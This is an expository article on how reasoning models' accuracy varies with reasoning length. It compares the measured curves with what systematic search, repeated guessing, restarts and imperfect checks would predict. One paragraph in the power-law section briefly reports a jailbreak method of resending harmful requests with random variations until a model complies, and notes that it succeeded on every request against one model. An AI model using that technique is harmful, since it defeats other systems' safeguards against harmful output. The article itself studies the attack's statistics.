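# How accuracy changes with reasoning length on hard and novel problems, and whether the curves look like search

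## Reasoning length, how it is controlled, and how it is plotted against accuracy

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before it answers. The training usually uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to a rewarded outcome. Accuracy on hard problems rises with trace length in many experiments and falls in some. A common explanation for the rise is that the trace is a written-out search, in which the model proposes a candidate solution, checks it, and tries another if the check fails. If so, a longer trace would contain more candidates, and the curve of accuracy against length should have a particular shape. Experimenters have measured enough of these curves to compare.

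### Tokens, attempts and branches

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are common words or pieces of longer ones. To produce a token, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then draws one entry, appends it and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same question usually yield different traces, often of quite different lengths. The trace ends when the model produces a special closing token, and the answer follows. Reasoning length is the number of tokens in the trace. OpenAI's current developer guide gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

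*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two standard ways to use more tokens on a question by whether later computation depends on earlier computation. In sequential scaling, the model extends one attempt, and each new line can build on or correct earlier ones. In parallel sampling, the model makes several independent attempts, and a rule picks one answer, most simply by choosing the most common one.

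Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe sequential scaling and parallel sampling using a single tree. Each node is a possible beginning of a response, each branch is a possible next token, and each leaf is a finished response. Sequential scaling follows one path further down, and parallel sampling collects many leaves. They add a third procedure that is a search by construction, in which a program outside the model keeps several unfinished attempts, scores them, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. A single long trace has no such program, and only one unfinished text exists at any moment. Hariri and colleagues point out that recovery from an early mistake then depends on the model revising itself further along the same path.

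### The o1 plots of 2024

The idea that a model does better when given longer to reason predates reasoning models, but two scatter plots made it famous. They appeared in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced the company's first reasoning model, o1. Both showed accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the United States mathematical olympiad, rising with the logarithm of computing power, which was spent on training in one plot and on answering in the other.

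The post also reported that GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 exams. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts and chose the best. The last two figures, which include the headline result of the period, already combined the two ways of spending tokens, long traces and parallel sampling.

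OpenAI said that o1 learned through training to correct its mistakes and to "try a different approach when the current one isn't working", which suggests a search. Outside a few published examples, nobody else could check this, because the company withheld the raw traces and showed users a summary written by the model. OpenAI still does not return the text of reasoning tokens, though it bills for them and reports how many a request used. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the company returns either a summary or nothing for its Claude models, together with a count of the raw tokens. Outside researchers studying the strongest commercial models therefore have mostly accuracy and length to work with. Models with open weights are easier to study, since anyone who runs them can read the whole trace.

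### Four ways to vary the length

To plot accuracy against length, experimenters need runs of different lengths. They use four methods to produce these runs, and the methods are suited to different questions.

**An instruction or an effort setting.** The experimenter tells the model how much to reason. Muennighoff and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction: a maximum number of tokens, a maximum number of steps of about 100 tokens each, and a general request to think for a short or a long time. Commercial models now have an effort setting. OpenAI's levels are "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max", though a given model may not support them all. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels from "low" to "max". The question and the model's weights stay fixed, but the whole trace may change from the first token because the model receives a different input. For Claude, the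 software writes the effort level into the prompt. A low-effort trace is therefore not the opening part of a high-effort trace, and it may follow a different method or skip checks. On Claude models the setting also affects tool calls and the visible answer, so a gain at higher effort need not come from the reasoning alone.

A **hard cap** stops the trace at a set number of tokens. If the prompt does not mention the cap, the text before the cut is what the model would have written anyway, so this is the cleanest way to measure what the model had achieved by a given point. Measured accuracy depends heavily on whether the experimenter then closes the trace and makes the model answer at once, or lets the run end without an answer, which counts as a failure. Commercial caps work in the second way. OpenAI warns that a request can run out of tokens before any visible output appears, and recommends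 that new users reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Runs can reach even a large cap. Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on competition mathematics with a cap of 81,920 tokens, and 16% of the runs reached it at high effort and none at low effort. Some of the 16% may have been close to a solution and others repeating themselves, but an accuracy figure does not distinguish between them.

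In a **forced continuation**, the software blocks the closing token when the model tries to end its trace and adds a word such as "Wait", so the model keeps writing. The trace up to that point stays fixed. The model would not have produced the text that follows unprompted, and the added word implies that something may be wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues combined this method with the hard cap and called the combination budget forcing.

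**Sorting by natural length.** The experimenter lets the model answer the same question many times without intervening, then compares the short runs with the long ones. In a variant, the experimenter keeps drawing runs until one fits a chosen length. The model, question and prompt stay fixed, but the experimenter does not assign the length of each run, so a run may be long because it was going badly.

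With the first of these methods, the length the model uses can be far from the length the experimenter requests. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes its models' levels as relative allowances. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at every level. Older Claude models accepted a number of tokens, but only as an upper limit. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the model may leave part of this allowance unused, especially above 32,000 tokens. Newer Claude models return an error if a request contains such a number, according to *Adaptive thinking* in Amazon's AWS documentation. The same level name can also mean different things in different models, since Anthropic recalibrated the levels between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

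Muennighoff and colleagues define control as the share of test runs whose token count falls within limits fixed beforehand. A hard cap scores 100% by definition when the only limit is an upper one. An instruction to the model may score much lower, and a plot of accuracy against the requested budget will then put points at the wrong lengths. If a model told to use 64,000 tokens stops after 20,000, the plot will show a flat stretch between those two values, where no extra reasoning took place. Plotting the tokens actually used removes this error but introduces another, because the model then partly determines the length of each run.

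### Reading an accuracy curve

An accuracy curve shows the share of a test's problems that a model answers correctly at each token budget, averaged over random variation between runs. Hariri and colleagues note that their formal definition does not require the curve to rise.

The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, as in the o1 plots, so that equal distances stand for equal multiples. A straight rising line on such an axis means

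accuracy = a + b × log₂(tokens),

where b is the number of percentage points gained with each doubling. Suppose b is five. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens buys five points for 1,000 extra tokens, while going from 16,000 to 32,000 buys the same five points for 16,000. The gain per token shrinks in proportion to the tokens already spent, although the line looks like steady progress. It must also bend somewhere, as accuracy cannot pass 100%.

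Averaging over problems can produce a curve with a shape that no single problem's curve has. Suppose a test has ten problems, and a model never solves each one below a certain length and always solves it above that length. If those lengths are 1,000 tokens, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 512,000, average accuracy rises by ten points with every doubling, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, even though accuracy on each problem jumps from 0% to 100% in one step. Real tests contain a similar mix. Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss at high effort 80 times on each of 3,600 graduate-level questions from the SuperGPQA test. Average accuracy was 45%, but the model never got 650 of the questions right and got 341 right every time. Extra tokens can do little to improve accuracy on the 341 and may do nothing on the 650, so the slope of the curve depends on how many questions of middling difficulty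 the test contains.

Accuracy may plateau as the reasoning budget grows because the remaining problems are beyond the model at any length, because the model has stopped using the extra budget, or because it is repeating itself. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 15 hard programming tasks and found that performance leveled off with both longer reasoning and more sampling. Sampling leveled off at 86.7% of tasks, even when the real test suite picked the best attempt. They argue that this had to happen because extra tokens drawn from the same weights and prompt add no new information about the correct answer. This is a weak explanation for why accuracy stops rising, since the solution to a mathematics problem follows from its statement and a solver can compute it without new information. Li and Shi also concede that their inequality limits information,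 not achievable quality. That leaves their experimental result, which covers only a small set of tasks. Vendors' advice suggests that more recent models level off too. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 that most of the gain is already there at "high", the third of its five levels, and that gains above it are uneven.

Small tests make all these shapes hard to read. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and an apparent gain of seven points is about two problems. For a model that solves about half of them, a 95% confidence interval (the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result) extends about 18 points either way, if the 30 problems count as a random sample of their kind. Running each problem many times reduces the random variation from individual runs but does not add problems. Hariri and colleagues compute their intervals with a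 bootstrap, which redraws the list of problems at random many times, with repetition, and records how much the accuracy changes. Their intervals therefore cover the choice of problems but not the variation that fresh runs would bring. Because two points on the same curve share their problems, comparing them problem by problem can establish a difference that their separate intervals would leave in doubt.

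### Answering correctly and solving at some point

The vertical axis needs as much care as the horizontal one. Final-answer accuracy counts the answer that the model, or the model together with a selection rule, actually submits. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, whichever answer anyone would have submitted. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

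pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

When k = 1, pass@k is ordinary accuracy, which is why the o1 plots are labelled pass@1. It rises quickly as k grows. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a 98% chance of at least one success in 80 attempts. Using that success requires picking it out from the failures, but pass@k counts the problem as solved whether or not anyone can do that.

Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 186 competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts at each problem. The Qwen model also scored every attempt without access to the correct answer, and the attempt with the highest score became the submission.

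| Model and effort | Pass@80 | Accuracy of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 91.9% | 75.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% |

For 8 to 16 of every 100 problems, at least one attempt was correct but the selection rule did not choose a correct one. A poor selection rule can even make accuracy lower than it would be with a single attempt. In a separate test on 120 problems, an older Qwen model scored 75.6% with a single attempt. Hariri and colleagues instead generated 80 attempts per problem and submitted the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. Accuracy dropped to 65.8%, even though at least one of the 80 attempts was correct on 91.7% of the problems (pass@80).

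The same gap can occur within one trace. A model may write down the right answer a third of the way through, doubt it, and finish with a wrong one. Final-answer accuracy can therefore fall as traces get longer, even though the share of traces that have contained the right answer at some point cannot fall.

In an externalized search, the model tries candidates in its written trace. It can fail to find the right candidate, or it can find it but fail to distinguish it from the wrong ones. If reasoning traces are externalized searches, the number of candidates tried, the chance that each is right and the reliability of the check should together determine how accuracy changes with length, including when it levels off and when it falls. Experiments can test whether the measured curves follow this pattern and whether a process other than search would produce the same curves.

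## What an ideal written-out search predicts as the token budget grows

A few definitions are enough to work out how accuracy would rise with the token budget if a trace were a search and every part of that search worked.

A search has states, moves, a goal, a check and a memory. In a Latin square puzzle, for example, the solver completes a partly filled grid so that each symbol occurs exactly once in every row and column. Each partly filled grid is a state, and a move writes a symbol into an empty cell or removes one. The goal is a full grid that obeys the rule. The check is whether any symbol repeats in a row or column, and the memory records the symbols already tried in each cell.

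In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) used this puzzle, among others, to study backtrack search, the method used by the fastest complete solvers of the time. The program builds a solution step by step, using a heuristic (a rule of thumb) to choose each step. When the partial solution breaks a rule, the program returns to an earlier choice and tries another option. It records the options it has tried at each open choice, so it never explores the same partial solution twice. If it runs out of options, it has proved that the puzzle has no solution.

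A reasoning model could do the same in words, and its trace would also serve as the memory. Every try costs tokens. If proposing and checking one candidate takes 500 tokens, a budget of 10,000 tokens pays for 20 tries, so a curve of accuracy against tries is also a curve of accuracy against tokens. Assume for now that the check is perfect, which means that it accepts every right candidate and rejects every wrong one. (A search with a faulty check can lose accuracy as it runs longer.)

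### Searching with and without a record

Suppose a question has N candidate answers, exactly one of them is right, and nothing favours one over another. A systematic search tries them in random order and never repeats one. Its accuracy after K tries is

accuracy = K / N, up to K = N.

A memoryless search draws every candidate afresh, with no record of earlier draws. If each draw is right with probability q, then

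accuracy = 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ,

which is the formula for pass@k with tries in place of attempts. With 20 candidates, q is 0.05, and the two searches compare as follows.

| Tries | Systematic search | Memoryless search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 25% | 23% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% |
| 40 | 100% | 87% |

The two searches do about equally well at first, because a memoryless search rarely repeats itself in its first few draws. The gap is widest at 20 tries, when the systematic search has covered everything and the memoryless search has spent many draws on repeats. On average, the systematic search needs 10.5 tries, compared with 20 for the memoryless search. A complete record of past tries therefore saves only about half the tries here, which is a sideways shift of roughly one doubling on a logarithmic axis.

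A real model would not propose candidates in random order. If its best guesses come first, accuracy on a single problem rises quickly at the start and slowly later, even though the search is systematic. Many rising curves for one problem are therefore consistent with the theory, and its firmest prediction is that accuracy does not fall as the token budget grows.

### Trees

Solving a hard problem usually takes a series of right choices. If there are b options at each of d steps, the candidates form a tree with bᵈ endpoints, and the work of covering them grows proportionally. With three options per step, a tree of depth 5 has 243 endpoints, one of depth 10 has 59,049, and one of depth 20 has about 3.5 billion.

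Multiplying the budget by ten adds log 10 / log b levels to the depth the search can cover. For b = 3 this is about 2.1 levels, whether the budget goes from 100 tries to 1,000 or from one million to ten million. If a test's problems have depths spread evenly from 1 to 20, and the search solves every problem shallow enough for its budget, each tenfold increase adds about 10 percentage points. Accuracy plotted against budget on a logarithmic axis is therefore a straight line. An earlier example produced such a line by assuming ten problems whose token thresholds doubled from one to the next, and tree search is one reason thresholds might be spaced like that.

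The slope of the line depends on two quantities:

gain per tenfold budget = 1 / (D × log₁₀ b),

where D is the number of depths in the test. With ten options per step, a tenfold budget would buy only 5 points on the same test. With an average of 1.5 options it would buy 28.

A solver can lower the effective number of options by ruling some out before it tries them. One of Gomes and colleagues' programs for completing Latin squares checked after every move that the empty cells in each row and column could still all receive different symbols. With this check, it solved 30 by 30 grids in under five minutes and completed small grids with almost no search. A model that reasons well about which options remain would show a steeper line. However, a test with depths from 1 to 10 also doubles the slope without any change in the solver, so a steep line may reflect the choice of test problems.

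### The same line from repeated guessing

A solver could also guess instead of searching the tree systematically. At each step it picks one of the three options at random, and at the end it checks the result. If the result is wrong, it starts again from the top, with no record of the paths it has tried. Each guess at a problem of depth d is right with probability 3⁻ᵈ. The next table gives average accuracy on the test with depths from 1 to 20. The systematic search here visits the endpoints of each tree in random order without repeats, so it can also find a deep solution early by chance.

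| Tries per problem | Systematic search | Repeated guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.1% | 21.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.4% | 31.6% |
| 10,000 | 43.8% | 42.0% |
| 100,000 | 54.2% | 52.5% |

Both columns rise by about ten points per row and stay about two points apart. On a test of 30 problems, such as one year's two AIME papers, that gap is less than one problem, so a test of that size could not distinguish them. The spread of difficulty across the test produces the line in both cases. On a single problem with N candidates, the difference would be clear, because after N tries systematic search is always right and repeated guessing is right about 63% of the time.

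Language models have produced near-straight lines from guessing of this kind. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from models that predate o1. They measured pass@k, which they call coverage. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000 on CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark. Pythia-160M, a still smaller open model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics questions with short answers. For the Llama-3 and Gemma models, coverage often rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples over several orders of magnitude. Because the samples were independent, the model could not use a failed answer to improve the next one.

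Brown and colleagues fitted these curves with the formula

coverage ≈ exp(a × kᵇ),

where k is the number of samples and a and b are constants fitted to each model and test. With both constants negative, coverage climbs towards 100% and never reaches it. The fit was good for most models and tasks but poor for some, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal mathematics proofs. When they plotted models of one family on a logarithmic axis, the curves had similar S-shapes and differed mainly in how far to the right they lay. A weaker model in the family needed a larger multiple of samples to reach the same coverage.

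On a single problem, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − q)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. The average failure rate over a test falls much more slowly, as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in k divides the rate by the same factor. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used Brown and colleagues' data to plot each of 128 MATH problems separately. The failure rate fell exponentially on every one, so the slower fall in the average came from the mixture of problems.

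A simple case shows how. Let q take every value between 0 and 1 equally often across the test. The average chance that k samples all fail is then

∫₀¹ (1 − q)ᵏ dq = 1 / (k + 1).

About 1% of problems remain unsolved after 100 samples and about 0.1% after 1,000. A single problem with q = 0.05 has a 0.6% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 samples and a chance below one in 10²² after 1,000. As k grows, the problems left over are those with a tiny q, so their number determines how fast the average failure rate falls. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large k and under mild conditions, the average failure rate falls as k⁻ᵇ exactly when the density of problems near q = 0 is proportional to qᵇ⁻¹.

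Their account also covers a case where the power law fails. Other researchers had repeatedly sent harmful requests to several models, with random variations, until a model complied. For most models, the average failure rate of these attacks followed a power law, but for Llama 3 8B it fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had succeeded against this model within the sampling limit, so the test had no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline in the average failure rate.

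A smooth rise in accuracy with the logarithm of tokens, as in OpenAI's o1 plots, is therefore weak evidence of search. A systematic search would produce it, but so would independent guesses on a test whose problems vary widely in difficulty. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to run the same problem many times or check whether the candidates in a trace repeat.

### Stopping before the search is finished

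A hard cap interrupts the model partway, and researchers studied interrupted computation before language models existed. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) considered a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the time available for each one varies widely. Dean and Boddy proposed what they called anytime algorithms, which a scheduler can pause and resume with little overhead, which return some answer whenever they are stopped, and whose answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. Zilberstein's (1996) survey, *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, covers the extension of this work to systems made of several anytime algorithms, where a controller must divide the time among them.

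Dean and Boddy described each procedure with a performance profile, a curve of the value of its answer against the time it has run. In a one-shot profile, the answer has no value until a certain moment and full value afterwards. In a profile with diminishing returns, the value keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Numerical approximation can have diminishing returns, since each round brings the result closer to the true answer.

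A search for a single right answer has a one-shot profile on any one run. Before the solver reaches the answer, it has only a list of candidates that failed. If the experimenter closes the trace at that point and makes the model answer, the model has to guess. Let s be the share of runs that have found the answer by then and g the chance that a forced guess is right. Measured accuracy is

accuracy = s + (1 − s) × g.

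On a four-option multiple-choice test, blind guesses are right 25% of the time (g = 25%), so a search that has succeeded in half its runs and guesses on the rest scores 62.5%. If the experimenter counts unfinished runs as failures, it scores 50%. Guesses raise the start of the curve and make it rise less steeply, but they do not make it fall as long as g stays the same or improves.

Averaging smooths out the steps, so a gradual rise in accuracy under a hard token cap can come from one-shot profiles, where the answer arrives all at once, as well as from answers that improve little by little.

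Dean and Boddy assumed that the value of an answer never falls with more time. Given a perfect check, a programmer can guarantee this by storing the best answer so far and replacing it only when the check ranks a new one higher. A reasoning trace has no separate store, so the model has to pick out its best answer from everything it has written. Brown and colleagues' results show how much this step can matter. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, while the largest gain from voting or a learned scoring model over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

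### One long run or several short ones

A budget of 20 tries can go to one run or be split among several independent ones. Splitting lowers the chance of success for the systematic search with 20 candidates, because each run has no record of what the others have tried. A single run of 20 tries always succeeds. Two runs of ten tries each succeed 50% of the time, so the chance that at least one does is 75%. Four runs of five tries reach 68%, and twenty runs of one try reach 64%, the same as a memoryless search, which splitting does not affect.

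This reasoning fails for a search that can get stuck. Gomes and colleagues added random tie-breaking to a backtracking search and ran it 10,000 times on the same puzzle, counting the backtracks in each run. On one 11-by-11 Latin square, half of the runs finished with one backtrack or fewer, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million.

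Such run times are heavy-tailed. The chance that a run takes longer than x falls only as a power of x:

P(run time > x) ≈ C × x⁻ᵅ, with α between 0 and 2.

When α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average run time. Gomes and colleagues estimated α for eight combinations of puzzle and program and got values between 0.10 and 0.67. The search trees are finite, so the true average is too, but the formula fitted the long runs over several factors of ten. The researchers' explanation is that a few choices in a puzzle settle most of the rest. A program that makes one of these choices badly near the start can spend an exponentially long time in a part of the tree with no solution.

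The remedy is to give up early and start again with new random choices. On a larger Latin square, a single run with 300 backtracks failed about 70% of the time. When the program restarted after every four backtracks, for the same total, it failed about 0.01% of the time. The runs are independent, so the failure rate after m short runs is the failure rate of one short run raised to the power m. A 0.01% failure rate over 75 short runs therefore implies that each one succeeded about 12% of the time. A single long run had nearly the same chance of succeeding in its first four backtracks, so the other 296 added less than 20 percentage points.

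The cutoff has to suit the problem. On a logistics puzzle, Gomes and colleagues measured an average total of 1,861 backtracks with a cutoff of 16. The average rose to 147,816 with a cutoff of 4, because the program almost never got far enough to succeed, and to 307,550 with a cutoff of 128,000. For a sports scheduling problem, the best cutoff they tried was 50,000.

Luby and colleagues had solved the general problem in 1993. If the distribution of run times is known, the best policy is to restart at a fixed cutoff. Otherwise, the program can use run lengths of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling the length each time it completes a pair of equal runs. This takes at most about T × log T, where T is the expected total run time of the best policy. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) notes that Luby and colleagues also proved that no policy can guarantee a better bound without knowing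 the distribution. Gomes and colleagues found the schedule too slow in practice and chose their cutoffs by experiment.

Restarts do not always help. On a block-stacking problem, Gomes and colleagues found no sign of a heavy tail, and restarting only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23. They also found no heavy tails on puzzles without a solution, where the program has to search the whole tree whatever it tries first. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) tested several heuristics with and without restarts, and restarts made them all worse on one class of problems, called market split.

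A reasoning model may therefore still be searching even if parallel sampling beats one long trace. A model that commits early to a hopeless method and keeps exploring it would behave like the stuck solver, and fresh attempts would help it. An experimenter can look for this by running one problem many times with a high token limit and plotting the share of unsolved runs against length on log-log axes. Gomes and colleagues used this plot, in which a heavy tail appears as a straight line and an ordinary tail bends sharply downward.

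### Five predictions

If a reasoning trace is an externalized search with a perfect check, measured accuracy and length should behave as follows.

1. Accuracy never falls as the token budget grows, provided that the model keeps its best answer and recognizes it. It can level off, either because the search has covered every candidate or because the remaining problems need far more tries than the budget allows.

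2. Reasoning length follows the amount of search that a problem requires. The model stops when the check accepts a candidate, so the average length is (N + 1) / 2 tries for a systematic search and 1 / q for a memoryless one. In a tree with three options per step, each further level triples it. A problem with a long statement that leaves few options open should get a short trace.

3. Irrelevant text costs tokens but not correctness. Suppose a distractor suggests ten wrong candidates in addition to the original 20. A systematic search is then right 67% of the time after 20 tries, where it would have been right every time without the distractor. It still reaches 100%, after 30 tries. Accuracy at a fixed budget can therefore drop, but the loss shrinks as the budget grows.

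4. One long attempt is at least as good as the same tokens split among several attempts, unless run times are heavy-tailed. If splitting wins, repeated runs of single problems should show a minority that go on for far longer than the typical run.

5. Novelty lowers the rate of success, not the direction of the curve. On an unfamiliar problem the model's proposals are less often right. If q falls from 0.05 to 0.005, twenty memoryless tries succeed about 10% of the time instead of 64%, and the model needs about 200 tries to regain that level. The curve moves to the right by a factor of ten and still rises. If the model would never propose the solution at all, the curve stays flat at zero. Brown and colleagues may have seen this on CodeContests, where none of the eight Pythia models solved a single problem in 10,000 samples.

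## How a search can lose accuracy by running longer

The prediction that accuracy never falls with a larger token budget assumes that the search can check answers perfectly. Most searches rely on an estimate instead, such as a score for an unfinished game, the probability of a translation or the results of a set of software tests. Since the early 1980s, researchers have found such searches that give worse answers when they run longer. A model could therefore be searching even if its accuracy falls as it reasons longer.

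### Looking further ahead in a game

A chess program usually cannot search to the end of the game. It looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions there with an evaluation function (a formula that estimates how good a position is) and works backwards, assuming that it will choose the move with the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the move with the lowest. Programmers call this minimax. Programs play chess and checkers better when they search deeper with minimax, and researchers long assumed that the same was true of every game.

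Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found that searching deeper can reduce accuracy in a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised to study search efficiency. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly assigned a 1 or 0. Two players take turns discarding half of the board, one splitting it vertically and the other horizontally, until one square remains. If that square contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. Otherwise, the opponent wins. The obvious evaluation function counts the 1s on the board.

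Nau looked at positions where one of the two available moves wins and the other loses, so choosing at random is right half the time. Ten moves from the end, a program chose correctly 67.5% of the time when it looked one move ahead, but only 58.1% of the time when it looked eight moves ahead. When it looked nine moves ahead, it was always right, because with one move left the count of 1s determines who wins.

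In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983), Nau compared Pearl's game with a variant that has the same rules but a different way of filling the board. In the variant, positions close together in the game tree tend to be similarly strong, as in chess. The table gives the share of correct choices seven moves from the end, with five options per move.

| Moves searched ahead | Pearl's game | Variant with related positions |
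|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

The evaluation function is more accurate near the end of the game. Used on its own, it picks the right move 59% of the time at 15 moves from the end and 95% of the time at three. A deeper search can still lose accuracy because it applies minimax over more levels. At each level, minimax treats the scores as exact and takes the highest or lowest, which favours scores that are wrong by a lot. For example, if a player has five losing options and the evaluation function independently wrongly scores each one as a win 5% of the time, at least one will look like a win 23% of the time.

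Nau removed the problem by treating the same scores as probabilities of winning and multiplying them up the tree as if they were independent. With two options per move, ten moves from the end, and a search eight moves deep, this rule was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% for minimax. The gain in actual play was small, with the new rule winning at most about 55% of its games against minimax. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) kept minimax and changed the evaluation function. Deeper search hurt when the function recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognized them at various levels.

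Later work suggests that this kind of failure, called lookahead pathology, is uncommon in real games. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that the pathology disappears when the evaluation errors are modelled suitably. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found it strongest in games with many options per move, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluation function with few distinct values, though it also appeared in some parts of chess. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarizes those findings and notes that researchers have also seen the problem in tasks without an opponent, which are closer to what a reasoning model does.

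Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that a search can lose accuracy by running longer even with a perfect evaluation function. They studied a method that grows a search tree gradually and rates each move by the average result of the positions below it. In some artificial games, if the program explores widely enough, the averages for good and bad moves become nearly equal deep in the tree, and averaging correct evaluations then leads to worse choices as the search continues.

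### Wider searches for a translation

Neural translation systems of the 2010s usually produced sentences by beam search. The system writes a translation word by word and, at each step, keeps a fixed number of the most probable unfinished versions. This number is called the beam size. A larger beam size lets the system explore more translations and find ones that the model assigns a higher probability.

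In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Knowles tested eight language pairs. In almost every case, translation quality rose with beam size up to a point and then fell. The best size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. When they divided each score by the length of the translation, the best size was usually between 30 and 50, but quality still dropped beyond it. According to *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019), Cohen and Beck found a similar decline in translation, image captioning and summarization.

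Accuracy fell mainly because wider beams gave shorter translations. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so each added word lowers it. A good 20-word translation with an average probability of 0.7 per word has a total probability of about 0.0008. If the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word, the empty translation scores higher. A beam of four would discard that option immediately, because many first words are more probable than stopping, but a beam of 1,000 may keep it.

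*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports this failure in a Russian-to-English system. Increasing the beam size from 10 to 1,000 lowered the system's score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, by more than 20 points. At the larger size, 37.3% of the outputs were empty. The researchers then added a tuned per-word bonus to each translation's score. With the beam still at 1,000, this raised BLEU by 22 points, to slightly above the uncorrected result for a beam of 10.

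The wide beam was the better search by the model's own score. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, describes using a narrow beam as hiding one error with another, because the system avoids bad translations that the model scores highly only by failing to find them. However, wider beams did not worsen results in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021), where models had to produce the correct grammatical form of a word.

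### A ceiling and a fall

An imperfect check does not always make accuracy fall. Suppose a search draws candidates at random and stops at the first one that its check accepts. Of the candidates, 5% are right, and the check accepts all of these. It also accepts 2% of the wrong ones. In the long run, accuracy is the share of accepted candidates that are right:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 72%.

Accuracy climbs towards this ceiling and stays there. Further tries cannot lower it, because the search ends as soon as it accepts a candidate. A harder problem, where fewer candidates are right, lowers the ceiling and also moves the curve to the right. If only 0.5% of candidates are right, the same check gives a ceiling of 20%.

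Now suppose that the search draws a fixed number of candidates and submits the one with the highest score. Again 5% are right, and they score above ordinary wrong answers. However, one candidate in a thousand is a wrong answer that scores above all the right ones. The submission is right if the sample contains a right answer and none of these traps, so with N candidates

accuracy = 0.999ᴺ − 0.949ᴺ.

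| Candidates | Perfect check | First accepted, 2% of wrong ones accepted | Highest score, 0.1% traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 72% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 72% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 72% | 0% |

The trap is far rarer than the check's errors in the middle column, but it lowers accuracy more in a large sample because the search will choose it even if it appears only once. The empty translation has the same effect. This may also explain the earlier result in which Hariri and colleagues chose the most probable of 80 attempts and got lower accuracy than with a single attempt.

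Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured a ceiling on the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach on short programming tasks. They sampled programs, used a benchmark's standard tests to accept or reject them, and ran a larger set of tests to see which accepted programs were correct. One wrong program converted decimal numbers to integers and passed because the standard tests for that task contained only integers. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For some of these models, the ceiling was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling would have let them match it.

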